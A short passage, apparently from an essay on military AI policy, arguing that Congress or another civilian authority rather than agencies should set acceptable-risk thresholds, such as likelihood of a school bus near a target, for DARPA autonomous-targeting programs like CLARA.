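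Having Congress or another civilian authority set the limits, instead of the agencies, would address much of the critics' case without ending the research. Before a program like CLARA begins, that authority could decide how likely it must be that a school bus is near a target before a system has to hold back. DARPA's evaluators would then test systems against that threshold, and a team could fail even if its system outperformed every existing one.
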